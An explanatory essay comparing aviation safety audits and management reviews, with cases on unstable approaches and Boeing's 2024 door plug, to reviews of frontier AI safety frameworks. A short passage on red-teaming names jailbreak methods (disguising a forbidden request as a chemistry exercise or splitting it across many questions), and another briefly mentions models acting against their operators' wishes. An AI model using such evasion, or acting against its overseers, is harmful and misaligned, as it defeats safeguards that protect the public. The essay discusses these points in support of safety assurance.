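# Safety audits and management reviews in aviation compared with periodic reviews of frontier AI safety frameworks

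## What audits, management reviews and AI framework reviews are

A safety audit is a planned check of an organisation's work against stated requirements. In a management review, senior managers regularly examine audit findings and other safety data and decide what to change. Airlines, airports, aircraft manufacturers and air traffic services carry out both as part of a safety management system (SMS), the organised set of policies, risk assessments, checks and training they use to manage safety.

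In 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models took up the related practice of publishing policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models and reviewing those policies periodically. The policies themselves, the European Union's Code of Practice for AI or US state laws call for these reviews.

Reviewers in both fields can confirm that staff followed every procedure without learning whether the procedures keep people safe. It therefore matters whether the reviewers tested the safeguards themselves and what the organisation changed as a result.

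### Safety management systems in aviation

National aviation authorities take their model of an SMS from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) divides the system into four components. For example, an airline may worry about pilots who continue a landing when the aircraft is too fast or too high. Under *safety policy and objectives*, senior managers commit the airline to reducing the danger, name the people responsible and provide the money. Under *safety risk management*, staff identify the hazard, estimate how likely it is to cause an accident and how bad that accident would be, and choose a safeguard, such as a rule that pilots must abandon any landing that is not stable by 1,000 feet. (A safeguard is any measure that reduces a risk; aviation texts call it a "safety risk control".) Under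 *safety assurance*, the airline checks whether pilots obey the rule and whether dangerous landings have become rarer. Under *safety promotion*, it trains pilots in the rule and explains why it exists.

ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extends the requirement for a safety management system (SMS) to certified heliports and to companies that fly remotely piloted aircraft internationally. It also renames the first SMS component "safety policy, objectives and resources". The changes apply from 26 November 2026.

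Audits and reviews are part of safety assurance. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) web guide *Safety Management System*, risk management determines whether a new or revised safeguard is adequate, and assurance evaluates whether it continues to work. The FAA's flowchart shows two responses to problems found during assurance. If the organisation has departed from requirements, it corrects the departure. If a safeguard does not work, the problem goes back to risk management, where staff analyse the system again and look for a better safeguard. An organisation that checks only for departures will therefore never send a problem back to risk management, so it will retrain a pilot who broke the landing rule without asking whether 1,000 feet was the right height.

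An internal audit is a planned check of an organisation's own work by people independent of the part they are checking. The auditor of a maintenance hangar, for example, must not be responsible for the hangar but may work for the same airline. ICAO says that organisations too small for this should consider using outside auditors, and that audit results should reach the accountable executive. This is the one senior person, usually the chief executive, who answers for the safety management system (SMS). The accountable executive controls money and staff, has the final say on safety issues and can stop the operation. They may delegate the daily running of the SMS but not accountability for it.

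### Plan-do-check-act and the management review

The term "management review" comes from outside aviation, from the management standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), especially ISO 9001. Factories, hospitals and software firms use ISO 9001, a quality management standard, to show customers that they can deliver consistently. ISO builds its management standards around a cycle called plan-do-check-act, which CSA Group, a standards body, traces to the statistician Walter Shewhart.

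ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the newest edition of ISO 9001, describes the cycle's four steps. An organisation plans by setting objectives, finding the resources to meet them, and working out what could go wrong. It then does what it planned. It checks by monitoring the work and measuring the results against its policies, objectives and requirements. Finally, it acts to improve the system, and the next round of planning starts from there. In the airline's case, managers write the landing rule (plan), pilots fly by it (do), analysts compare flight recordings with the rule and count the bad landings (check), and managers change the rule, the training or both (act).

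An internal audit is one of the checks an organisation makes on itself. In a management review, which follows the checks, managers decide how to act on the results. ISO notes that organisations carry out internal audits partly to provide information for the management review. *Practical advice on compliance with Clause 9.3 requirements*, by the training firm deGRANDSON, quotes ISO 9001's central requirement that top management review the system at planned intervals to ensure its "continuing suitability, adequacy, and effectiveness". *ISO 9001 Management Review*, by 9001Simplified, points out that the standard lets the organisation choose the interval. deGRANDSON's advice opens by asking readers whether their own reviews are just a "rubber stamp", which suggests that some of the firm's clients hold the meeting because an auditor will later ask for the minutes.

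In aviation, ICAO lists management reviews among the ways to judge an SMS and suggests that the organisation's highest safety committee carry them out. This committee, often called the safety review board, includes the accountable executive and senior managers, with the safety manager as adviser. It monitors whether the organisation puts safeguards in place on time and whether its efforts to reduce risk are working overall. Below it, safety action groups of managers and front-line staff look at particular safeguards. The board's membership matters because the organisation can't act on a finding that calls for a new simulator or 50 more mechanics until it reaches someone who can pay for them.

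### Frontier AI developers and their frameworks

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. These models answer questions, write software and, increasingly, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A developer's framework is its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from such models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

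The frameworks have different names but much the same core. Each company picks a few kinds of harm grave enough to plan for, such as help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or a model that acts against the wishes of the people running it. For each harm, it describes a level of ability at which the danger becomes serious, such as being able to give real help to someone with only basic scientific training who wants to make a pathogen. It tests new models to see whether they have reached that level or are getting close, and commits to particular safeguards if they have reached it. The framework also sets out who makes these decisions and how the company will revise the text.

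The safeguards, which AI texts usually call "mitigations", fall into a handful of types. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Because users find ways round the training, developers add filters, which are separate programs that read what a user types and what the model writes, and block exchanges about, say, producing nerve agents. Access controls limit who can use a model, through identity checks, bans on abusive accounts, or release only to organisations the company has vetted. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters. For monitoring, software or staff check records of use, and of what AI systems do inside the company's own network, for misuse or misbehaviour that the other measures did not stop.

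Testers can try out most of these safeguards directly. In red-teaming, people or programs try to defeat a safeguard. For example, they disguise a forbidden request as a chemistry exercise or spread it over 20 innocent-looking questions, then count how often the filter misses it. Aviation has no equally convenient test for an airliner's crew in service, though simulators come close.

Reviews of AI safety frameworks take several forms. In a compliance review, the company's own staff or an outside party check whether the company did what its framework says. The EU Code of Practice requires a broader framework assessment at least every 12 months. Some developers also publish periodic reports on the risks of their models and the state of their safeguards. The practice is young, and its roles are less settled than in an aviation safety management system (SMS), where auditors gather evidence and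 a board with a budget decides what to do about it. A single AI review may do both jobs or only one.

### Adherence, adequacy and effectiveness

Any of these reviews can assess three things about a safeguard. *Adherence* is whether the organisation followed its own procedures. *Adequacy* is whether the procedures and safeguards, as planned, suit the risk. *Effectiveness* is whether a safeguard reduces the risk in practice, everywhere it should run.

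For example, an office building's procedure might require fire doors that close by themselves and resist fire for 30 minutes, and a caretaker who inspects each door every month and signs a log. If the log is complete, the procedure is being followed. But if a tenant began storing lithium batteries in the basement last year, a fire there could burn through a 30-minute door before the people on the top floor got out, so the procedure no longer suits the risk. The inspections could continue for another ten years without revealing this, because the caretaker only checks the doors against the procedure and nobody checks whether the procedure still suits the building.

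Without the batteries, the doors are the right ones, a monthly inspection is reasonable, and the log is still complete. Two days after the latest inspection, the spring that closes the third-floor door snaps, and the door stands open until the next inspection. Adherence and adequacy are both in order, but smoke would still fill the staircase in a fire. The other 11 doors work but would do little to protect people on those stairs, so effectiveness has to cover every place where a safeguard should run. A filter on an AI model can fail in the same way if it works as designed on the company's chat website but another route to the model bypasses it.

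Conversely, if the caretaker forgets to sign the log for six months while every door closes and holds, adherence has failed but the building is as safe as before. However, the owner no longer has a way of knowing that it is safe.

ISO and ICAO define effectiveness differently, so the word can mean different things in two audit reports. ISO defines it as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". The first half of that definition measures adherence, so an organisation that carried out all its planned inspections could claim considerable effectiveness before anyone had checked the results. ICAO's guidance for governments' own safety programmes is stricter, defining effectiveness as meaning that "the outcome produces the desired result each time". Under that guidance, assessors first check whether the elements of a programme are "present and suitable",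 later whether they are operating, and finally whether they are effective.

### Why a review may stop at adherence

Adherence is usually the easiest of the three to check. The procedure and records already exist, and an auditor who isn't a fire engineer can sample 40 records in an afternoon. To find out whether a door resists fire for 30 minutes, someone has to burn one. Experience in service gives little help because fires are rare, and nobody learns anything about the doors in ten years without one. Airliner crashes and, so far, biological attacks planned with the help of an AI model are also too rare for experience to help much.

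Findings on adherence are also harder to dispute than findings on adequacy. An auditor can check whether the log was signed, but two competent engineers may disagree about whether a 30-minute fire door is enough for a basement full of batteries. The manager who chose the door has an interest in the outcome of that disagreement, and may well sit on the board that receives the audit. A finding that the caretaker missed the March check embarrasses the caretaker rather than the manager.

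Even ICAO's careful guidance leans towards compliance. It insists that internal audits assess both compliance and effectiveness, and lists questions for each. The seven compliance questions include whether a procedure exists, whether it is in writing, and whether all the staff concerned follow it consistently, which auditors can't settle from documents alone. Two of the six effectiveness questions, whether the organisation regularly reviews the procedure and whether it assesses the risks when the procedure changes, could equally be compliance questions, and an auditor could answer both from the files. Only one or two, chiefly whether the procedure consistently achieves its purpose, require the auditor to find out what happens to the risk. Numerical targets can make this worse. ICAO warns that people and departments sometimes focus on reaching a target and lose sight of its purpose, which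 could easily happen with a target such as "all audits completed on schedule".

Adherence still matters. A rule protects nobody if pilots ignore it, and an organisation that cannot show that it follows its own procedures cannot say whether they work. But how much an adherence check reveals about safety depends on how good the procedures are. ICAO describes most aviation safety regulations as general-purpose safeguards set by the state, and many of them draw on decades of accident investigations. An airline that follows such a rule has good grounds for thinking that it has reduced a risk. AI developers wrote the first frameworks in 2023, about harms that had mostly not happened yet, and have revised them several times since. A finding that an AI company followed its framework is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a finding that an airline followed its manual, so the adequacy and effectiveness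 of the procedures are more important questions in an AI review.

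## How an airline's audits and management reviews lead to change

An airline that flies passengers abroad must check both that its staff follow procedures and that its safeguards work. Annex 19, the ICAO standard on safety management, requires it to "validate the effectiveness of safety risk controls", and American and European law contain similar wording. Improvement depends on someone testing the safeguards on real flights and on the results reaching a manager who has to act on them.

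### What the rules require

Appendix 2 of Annex 19 lists twelve elements that every SMS must contain. Elements 3.1 to 3.3 make up safety assurance, the component that covers audits and reviews.

ICAO recently rewrote element 3.1, which covers monitoring. The old wording required an airline to have the means to verify its safety performance and to validate the effectiveness of its safeguards. Under Amendment 2, applicable from 26 November 2026, the airline must measure and monitor both its safety performance and its progress towards its own safety objectives, and validate the effectiveness of its safeguards. The requirement on objectives is more explicit than before, while the phrase about effectiveness is unchanged. A note to the element describes internal audit as "one means" of doing this work, so an airline may also use other methods, such as analysing flight recordings.

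Element 3.2, on the management of change, requires an airline to have a process for identifying changes that could alter its risks, such as a new aircraft type or a new destination with a short runway, and for managing the resulting risks. Amendment 2 did not change this element. Element 3.3 requires the airline to monitor and assess its SMS processes to maintain or improve the effectiveness of the whole system. The amendment only replaces "continuously" with "continually" in this element. None of the three elements mentions a management review, which ICAO covers in its guidance instead.

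Governments apply ICAO standards to airlines through national law and must notify ICAO of any standard they do not apply. ICAO expects airlines and other organisations to need one to two years to update their processes for the revised SMS provisions, and two to five years for the changes to safety performance measurement. Many airlines will therefore follow the old wording for some time, but it already required them to test effectiveness.

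The United States sets out its version in Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 5), which the government publishes online in the eCFR as *Safety Management Systems*. Section 5.71 requires an airline to collect data on its own safety through eight kinds of activity, including audits, accident investigations and a confidential system in which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. Section 5.73 requires the airline to assess its performance against its safety objectives, partly to "evaluate the effectiveness of the safety risk controls" and identify any that do not work. The assessment must include reviews by the accountable executive. Section 5.75 requires the airline to have processes for correcting the deficiencies it finds.

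Part 5 also requires the accountable executive to regularly review safety performance and "direct actions necessary to address substandard safety performance". Managers whom the executive appoints must monitor whether safeguards work and report back. Part 5 sets no specific interval for the executive's reviews and does not require auditors to be independent of the work they audit. The airline must keep the results of its safety assurance work for at least five years and show the FAA, on request, that its SMS meets the requirements.

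Sections 5.73 and 5.75 make the distinction in the FAA's flowchart legally binding. The airline must send an ineffective safeguard or a new hazard back to risk management, but it need only correct a failure to comply. If pilots regularly ignore a rule, managers could classify this as non-compliance and remind the pilots of the rule. They could also classify the rule as an ineffective safeguard, in which case the law requires them to examine what is wrong with it. Whether the airline must examine the rule can therefore depend on how someone in the safety department labels the same facts.

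The EU's regulation on air operations, No 965/2012, requires an airline to identify hazards, act on them and verify that those actions are effective. It separately requires a compliance monitoring function, which checks whether the airline meets the relevant requirements and reports its findings to the accountable manager, the European name for the accountable executive, to ensure that corrective action follows. A manager who reads only the compliance monitoring reports may therefore see a clean record and miss evidence about effectiveness held by another department.

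### Who audits and who must act

ICAO's guidance, the *Safety Management Manual*, is more specific than its standard about what an audit should deliver. According to the manual, internal auditors should tell the accountable executive and senior managers whether the organisation complies with regulations and with its own policies and procedures. They should also report whether safeguards work, whether earlier corrective actions worked, and whether the SMS as a whole works.

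ICAO says internal audits should focus mainly on the "policies, processes and procedures" behind the safeguards, and it recommends combining them with safety performance indicators. These are numbers that an organisation tracks over time, such as how many landings in every 1,000 touch down too far along the runway. ICAO advises airlines to track frequent minor events as well as accidents. An airline may go 20 years without an accident, but it will have long landings every month, and managers can act when the number rises.

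Auditors should plan their work around the activities where a failure would be most dangerous and the results of earlier audits. When they find a fault, the organisation should look for its cause, draw up a plan to correct it and pass the analysis to the people who manage risk. For example, if mechanics keep forgetting to sign a maintenance record, the cause may be a rushed handover between shifts, which a reminder to sign would not fix. Later audits should check progress on the plan.

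The management review, often carried out by the safety review board, lets senior managers consider audit findings alongside flight data, staff reports and investigations. ICAO describes it as an opportunity to look for overall trends in all the available information and to ask whether the organisation is meeting its safety objectives.

When managers decide to change a procedure, ICAO advises them to treat the change as a possible source of risk. They should define the change, work out whom it affects, look for new hazards, and consider whether it weakens any existing safeguard. They should then write a plan that sets out who will do what and by when, and have the person with overall responsibility sign it. The plan should also cover what happens afterwards, including whether the change needs an audit. ICAO adds that "any assumptions made need to be tested."

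Audits by the aviation authority or an industry association help the airline check the work of its own auditors. If outside auditors find serious faults that the internal audits missed, as the FAA did at Boeing after a door plug blew out of a 737 in January 2024, the airline needs to fix its internal audits as well as the faults.

### A landing rule that passes its audit

The rule on unstable approaches shows how a safeguard can seem sound when written down but fail in practice. An approach is stable when the aircraft is on the correct path, at about the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Under the industry standard described in Gronlund's *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes*, the aircraft must be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground when the pilots are flying on instruments, for example in cloud, or by 500 feet in clear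 weather. If it is not, the crew must go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again.

A hypothetical auditor checks this safeguard at an airline with 100,000 flights a year. The operations manual contains the rule in the same words that the regulator has seen. The training department can show that every pilot has read it and practised go-arounds in the simulator within the required period. A sample of 40 pilot files has no gaps. The auditor can answer yes to most of ICAO's compliance questions, because the procedure exists, is in writing and meets the requirements.

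The harder question is whether everyone concerned follows the procedure consistently. The auditor could ride in the cockpit on a few dozen flights, but would see only about one unstable approach in every 25 landings, and the pilots would know that someone was watching. So the audit is likely to close with no findings, or with a minor one about an out-of-date page in the manual.

An airline can settle the question with flight data. Airliners record their speed, height, position and control settings throughout a flight, and analysts can use software to find every approach that was unstable below the required height. Blajev and Curtis (2017) compiled such figures for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*. They report that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in 95% to 97% of those cases. At the imaginary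 airline, even the lower figures would mean 3,500 unstable approaches a year, with crews breaking the rule by landing from more than 3,300 of them, or about nine a day.

Later research in the United States found much the same. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), a group drawn from airlines, unions, manufacturers and the FAA combined flight recordings, weather records, and reports from pilots and controllers, covering 2015 through 2018. The group found that 97% of approaches were stable, and that crews went around from only 3% of the unstable ones and only 16% of the egregiously unstable ones. Compliance varied so much between airlines that the group called for more research into the reasons. An airline therefore has to measure its own go-around rate rather than assume it matches the industry's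 3%.

These breaches are serious. About 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing, and Blajev and Curtis cite an analysis estimating that a go-around would have prevented more than 80% of those, which suggests that going around could prevent roughly half of all accidents. The estimate is rough because analysts had to judge afterwards what a different decision would have achieved, and Blajev and Curtis concede that such studies are "somewhat subjective". Nearly all landings after an unstable approach still end safely, so pilots who break the rule regularly get misleading evidence that it is too strict. An airline that counted only its accidents could go for years without noticing a problem.

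### Why crews land anyway

Blajev and Curtis used two surveys by the Presage Group, a research and consulting company, to find out why pilots break a rule they know. In the first, 2,340 pilots described what they had seen, felt and thought during a recent approach that was unstable at or below the required height. Some had both landed from such an approach and gone around. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall one or the other, so that they could compare the circumstances without pilots choosing whichever reflected better on them.

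The results suggested problems with the rule as well as with the pilots. Pilots were poorly aware of the risks of approach and landing, and crew members did not communicate effectively about whether to go around. But pilots also considered the criteria unrealistic for the conditions they fly in. If they are right about some of the criteria, more training in the rule will not help much.

The second survey went to airline managers. It attracted 880 visits, but only 164 people completed it, and the researchers analysed answers from 128. Blajev and Curtis concluded that managers were generally disengaged from the problem, saw little risk in it, and knew little about how much it contributed to accidents. They took the poor response as further evidence of disengagement, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that the 128 may not be typical. Managers who care about go-arounds were presumably more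 likely to fill in a questionnaire about them, so disengagement could be greater than the survey found.

Blajev and Curtis advised airlines to set a target for the compliance rate and to follow up, without punishment, every approach that ended in an unstable landing. They also wanted industry bodies and regulators to amend their audit programmes to cover the problem. This suggests that existing audits covered it poorly or not at all, although compliance had been consistently low for many years.

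### Changing the rule and measuring again

Suppose the flight data now reach the imaginary airline's safety review board. The board could simply remind the pilots of the rule. ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin*, from Australia's transport accident investigator, describes a response that was partly a reminder. After the crew of an Embraer 190 continued an unstable approach near Darwin in February 2025, a notice restated the operator's "non punitive" go-around policy and its requirement to report all unstable approaches. It also clarified which approaches one provision applied to. Such a notice may be a reasonable response to a single event in which the crew misunderstood something, but it is a weak response to more than 3,300 breaches a year by pilots who mostly know the rule.

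The board could also enforce the rule strictly, but go-arounds carry risks too. Flight crews report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. If that rate held, turning 3,300 unstable landings into go-arounds would produce about 330 more such outcomes each year. Blajev and Curtis argue that a crew should go around only when continuing is the riskier choice. The board therefore has to ask whether the rule is adequate, meaning whether it requires go-arounds in the right cases. If the board treats the rule as an ineffective safeguard, Part 5 requires the airline to return the problem to risk management, where staff must judge whether the risk will be acceptable under any new rule before the airline adopts it.

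Two Canadian airlines have gone through this process and published their results. Porter Airlines, where Gronlund was director of flight operations, started in 2015 by changing what pilots say to each other. Under its old procedure, the pilot who was not flying checked silently at 500 feet and, if something was wrong, could only call "go around", a drastic thing to say to a colleague who may be about to correct the problem. Under the new procedure, this pilot must speak at 500 feet and again at 100 feet, either to confirm that the aircraft is stable or to name what is wrong. Hearing the deviation aloud is meant to prepare the crew for a go-around. Porter also told pilots that it would not hold a go-around against them.

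Porter then returned to the flight data and found that go-arounds had risen from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights, and that more of them happened close to the ground. Gronlund reads the second change as a sign that crews were correcting minor deviations and making fewer unnecessary go-arounds. An outside survey found almost universal support among Porter's pilots.

The overall go-around rate is a poor measure of compliance, however, because crews also go around when another aircraft is still on the runway or a controller tells them to. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's data, unstable approaches accounted for less than a quarter of all go-arounds. A better measure would be the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around. A brochure for a workshop by the Presage Group, which helped Porter design the new procedure, quotes Gronlund as saying that go-arounds from unstable approaches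 doubled while unnecessary ones fell. The brochure is an advertisement, and if an airline started at the industry's 3%, doubling would still leave crews landing from 94 of every 100 unstable approaches.

Air Canada changed its rule for unstable approaches after studying the problem from 2018 to 2020. Its *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* describes a project that took up proposals from the Flight Safety Foundation's research, which the Foundation wanted airlines to try before it adopted them. Crews still aim to be stable by 500 feet, but the new limit for unstable approaches is 200 feet. Between the two heights, a crew that is slightly fast has time to slow down instead of having to choose between breaking the rule and abandoning an approach it could easily have corrected.

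The airline extended the rule to landings because just over half of the aircraft that leave the runway on landing had a stable approach. In these cases, the trouble starts in the last few seconds, too late for a rule about the approach to help. Air Canada now defines the best zone for touching down. If the aircraft floats past it, one pilot must keep calling this out until the crew resolves the problem. The crew must go around if the aircraft floats past a further limit, which depends on the aircraft's performance and is never more than 4,000 feet along the runway. From 2021 to 2023, 153 of the airline's landings touched down beyond 3,000 feet, but only two of them went past the new limit. A fixed limit of 3,000 feet would have required 151 more go-arounds.

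Air Canada's rate of unstable approaches that continued to landing fell from 1.10 in 2019 to 0.36. The airline's presentation does not give the units, and it reports a 74% reduction, although the two rates give 67%. Part of the fall could come from the new definition, if the airline stopped counting crews that were unstable at 500 feet and stable by 200. Two measures that depend less on the definition also fell, which offers some reassurance that the improvement is real. Approaches well above the proper descent path fell from 1.65 to 0.37, and landings at high speed fell from 1.58 to 0.31.

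Even so, the airline introduced the new procedures as the Covid-19 pandemic began. Airports were unusually quiet for part of the period, so controllers probably had less need to keep aircraft fast and close together. Neither airline compared its results with those of a similar carrier that had changed nothing. The evidence that the new rules caused the improvement is therefore suggestive, and stronger for Air Canada because several measures moved together. An airline could get a firmer answer by still counting approaches under the old definition after changing the rule, and by introducing the change on one type of aircraft several months before the others.

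Both airlines nevertheless started from what crews did on ordinary flights, changed the safeguard, and looked at the flight data again. An audit of manuals could not have prompted this. Neither account credits an auditor with finding the problem.

### How regulators grade the system

Inspectors need to be able to tell whether an airline has a working process of this kind or only a manual that describes one. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), in which 18 aviation authorities including the FAA and the EU's aviation safety agency share methods, wrote the *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019) for this purpose. Its tables cover every part of the system, and airlines can also use them to evaluate themselves. For each part, the evaluator looks for evidence, such as documents, records and interviews, and chooses one of four grades. *Present* means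 the airline has documented the item. *Suitable* means it fits the organisation's size, nature and complexity and the risk in its work. *Operating* means staff are using it and it produces an output. *Effective* means it achieves the desired outcome and has a positive effect on safety.

The indicator closest to the Annex 19 duty is that the airline verifies or audits its safeguards "to confirm they are working and effective". The table applies this indicator's four grades to the rule on unstable approaches.

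| Grade | What an inspector would find at the airline | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A written process for checking whether crews obey the rule and whether it works | None; the grade only establishes that there is a procedure to follow |
| Suitable | The process sets out who checks, how and when, and covers contractors | Adequacy |
| Operating | Analysts count the unstable approaches that end in a landing and report the number | Adherence |
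| Effective | Managers act on the number to make sure that the safeguard works and landings are safe | Effectiveness |

The tool's grades match adherence, adequacy and effectiveness only loosely, because they apply to the processes of the SMS rather than the safeguards themselves. "Suitable" describes the checking process, so an airline could earn that grade with a well-designed process for checking a badly designed landing rule. In principle, the process would expose the rule, but an inspector who stopped at "suitable" would not learn whether it had. Effectiveness, in the sense of a safeguard that works everywhere it should run, also goes further than the tool's definition. An airline might reduce unstable landings on its jets but overlook a small fleet of turboprops that it does not include in its flight data programme, and an inspector would have to think to ask about them.

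Three more indicators cover internal audit: the airline should have an audit programme with a schedule and procedures, someone responsible for audits should have direct access to the accountable executive, and the airline should analyse the causes of each finding and take corrective action. To reach "suitable", the audit programme must cover all the applicable regulations, and its auditors must be independent. To reach "operating", staff must follow the programme and report its results to senior managers.

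The description of an "effective" audit programme is less demanding than it sounds. It includes staff reporting potential breaches without waiting for an auditor, and the accountable executive and senior managers actively asking about the status of audits. These are good signs, but neither shows that the audits find the faults that exist. Research on audit quality has addressed that question more directly. SM ICG does suggest comparing the results of internal and outside audits, which would reveal faults that only the internal team misses, but not those that both teams miss because they read the same manuals.

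The indicator for corrective action sets a higher standard. At the "effective" grade, the airline looks for causes in the wider system and verifies that its corrections worked. Under the guidance, evaluators also look for repeat findings and overdue actions, which an airline cannot easily excuse. If an airline has closed the same finding three times in three years, its corrections did not work.

The tool's only indicator for continuous improvement is that the organisation continuously monitors and assesses its SMS processes to maintain or improve the system's overall effectiveness. The lowest grade requires a process for reviewing the system. At "suitable", the reviews are periodic, draw on data from inside and outside the airline, and involve senior managers. An airline is "operating" when there is evidence that it holds the reviews and takes appropriate action. At "effective", the top grade,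 it uses several sources of information, including data analysis that supports its decisions. This grade covers how well informed the managers are, but it does not directly cover whether their decisions made flights safer. To raise that question, an inspector has to rely on the grade's general definition, which includes a "positive safety impact".

### What the grades cannot measure

SM ICG tells regulators not to treat a lack of effectiveness as a finding. Before the authority approves an airline's SMS, it should insist that every process is present and suitable, which inspectors can establish largely from documents. Once the system is running, inspectors should issue a finding if a process is not operating. If it is operating but not effective, they may make an observation that suggests improvements. An airline that counted its unstable landings every month for five years, reported them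 to the right committee and never reduced them could therefore pass its inspections with only suggestions for improvement. In the United States, Part 5 would still require the airline to correct the deficiencies that its own assessments identified, but SM ICG's tool gives inspectors little means of making it do so.

One reason for this caution is that the evaluation involves judgements that, SM ICG warns, may be subjective. An airline could contest a formal finding that rested on one inspector's opinion. SM ICG recommends training, teams of evaluators and comparisons of how different inspectors use the tool. It also advises against adding the grades up into a score, because scoring could encourage the wrong behaviour. If an authority insists on scores, SM ICG suggests giving much more weight to "effective", so that airlines gain little by stopping at the lower grades, and it rules out a pass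 mark.

An item that the airline has not written down cannot be present, so it cannot be operating or effective either. Oddly, this means a small operator could have excellent results and still miss even the lowest grade on this point. Its chief pilot might go through the recordings of every flight with the crew, and its crews might fly excellent approaches as a result, but the practice would not count until someone wrote it down. SM ICG requires documentation because it makes results repeatable, which is a fair reason, since the chief pilot may retire. But the grade then measures how far the operator can count on its good results lasting, as well as how good they are.

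The grades don't measure how much risk an airline carries. Two airlines can both be graded "effective" even if crews at one go around from 10% of unstable approaches and crews at the other from 60%, as long as each airline has improved and can show it. The tool also can't reveal a hazard that nobody at the airline has noticed. Inspectors can grade the airline's process for identifying hazards, and the breadth of its sources is some evidence of how thorough it is, but they won't notice that a hazard is missing from the airline's list unless they already know about it.

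Grading is hardest where failures are rare. Unstable approaches happen every day, so an airline that changes a rule in January can have a useful measure of its effect by June. Most airlines never have to evacuate a burning aircraft. An inspector can time cabin crew as they open the doors in a drill, but the drill has no smoke and no passengers reaching for their bags. The airline can honestly claim an "effective" process for emergency training based on its drills, but neither the airline nor the inspector can be sure how the crew would perform in a fire.

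## Boeing's audits before and after the 2024 door plug accident

When Boeing built the 737 that lost a panel from its cabin wall in January 2024, it already had internal audits, a voluntary safety management system (SMS) and a system for employees to report concerns. Its auditors had repeatedly found faults in the process that let the aircraft leave the factory unsafe. Boeing had responded each time, and the FAA had accepted the corrections.

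### A door plug opened without a record

Alaska Airlines flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024 with 177 people on board. About six minutes later, at roughly 14,800 feet, a door plug blew out beside row 26, where the window seat was empty. The plug was a panel, 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, that filled an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely back at Portland.

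Four bolts should have stopped the door plug from sliding up off its supports. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, concludes that all four were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights and came free on Flight 1282.

The bolts went missing at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023. Boeing staff had found five faulty rivets beside the plug, and mechanics from Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier of the fuselage, had to replace them. To reach the rivets, someone had to take out the bolts and open the plug. Boeing required a removal record whenever workers disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted, but nobody created one for the plug. The record would have listed the steps for putting the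 plug back and the inspections that had to follow.

Someone opened the plug on 18 September, and someone closed it the next evening, when none of the staff allowed to work on doors were on shift. A photograph a worker sent that evening shows the plug shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. On 20 September, a quality inspector signed off the rivet job. The inspector told investigators that this meant checking that colleagues had signed the earlier steps, without looking at the aircraft. By then, wall panels hid the empty bolt holes. Boeing's later review found that the inspector should have repeated the inspections, but nothing in the paperwork showed that anyone had worked on the plug.

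The investigators never established who opened or closed the door plug. The day before it was opened, staff had noted in the factory's tracking system that any removal needed a record first, so at least some people knew the rule. The NTSB therefore claims only that a confusing instruction and limited training made removal without a record more likely, not that the instruction caused this lapse.

### What the audits had found

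Boeing's rules for removal records were in an instruction called "Perform Part or Assembly Removal". By 2023 it was more than 50 pages long, linked to several other instructions, and had more text about exceptions than about when workers needed a record. Boeing had been receiving warnings about removals for years.

| Source | Period | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audits of the 737 line | November 2021, October 2022 | Unauthorised removals after a poor review of work instructions; inconsistent identification of removed parts |
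| Internal audits of other production lines | May 2021 to October 2023 | Weak controls on removals; failure to create a record before removing a part |
| Compliance cases with the FAA | 2018 to 2023 | 16 cases citing the instruction, of which Boeing disclosed nine and the FAA raised seven |
| Employees' reports | January 2019 to April 2024 | 35 reports about the instruction |

The NTSB does not say how many findings Boeing had, so it is hard to judge how much removals stood out from the factory's other problems at the time. Some of the cases were minor, such as loose connectors. But one that Boeing disclosed involved a wing panel that came off in flight, which should have made clear how serious a removal error could be.

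Boeing made substantial changes to the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023, partly because of audits and partly in scheduled reviews. From 2020 to 2023 it also sent staff 12 "quality alerts" about removals, usually by email. Seven of them dealt with the paperwork, including one on 24 July 2023, eight weeks before someone opened the plug without any paperwork. Boeing also ran workshops and training. Every manufacturing and quality employee on the 737 line completed a course on removals each year Boeing assigned it, including 2020 and 2022.

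### Why the corrections failed

Most of these corrections were based on the assumption that workers needed to hear the rule again or in more detail. A former vice president for total quality at Boeing said that when the company found people not following the instruction, it tried to clarify it or add information, and the instruction became more complex over time. A conscientious organisation can easily make this mistake because each addition responds to a real finding. Together, the additions produced a document that few mechanics would want to consult during a shift.

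Boeing cut production after two fatal 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, lost more staff in the pandemic, and from 2022 hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen in a decade from nearly half to 25–30%. ICAO's element on the management of change calls for this kind of change to be assessed, but the NTSB found that Boeing had not formally assessed the risks of these workforce changes.

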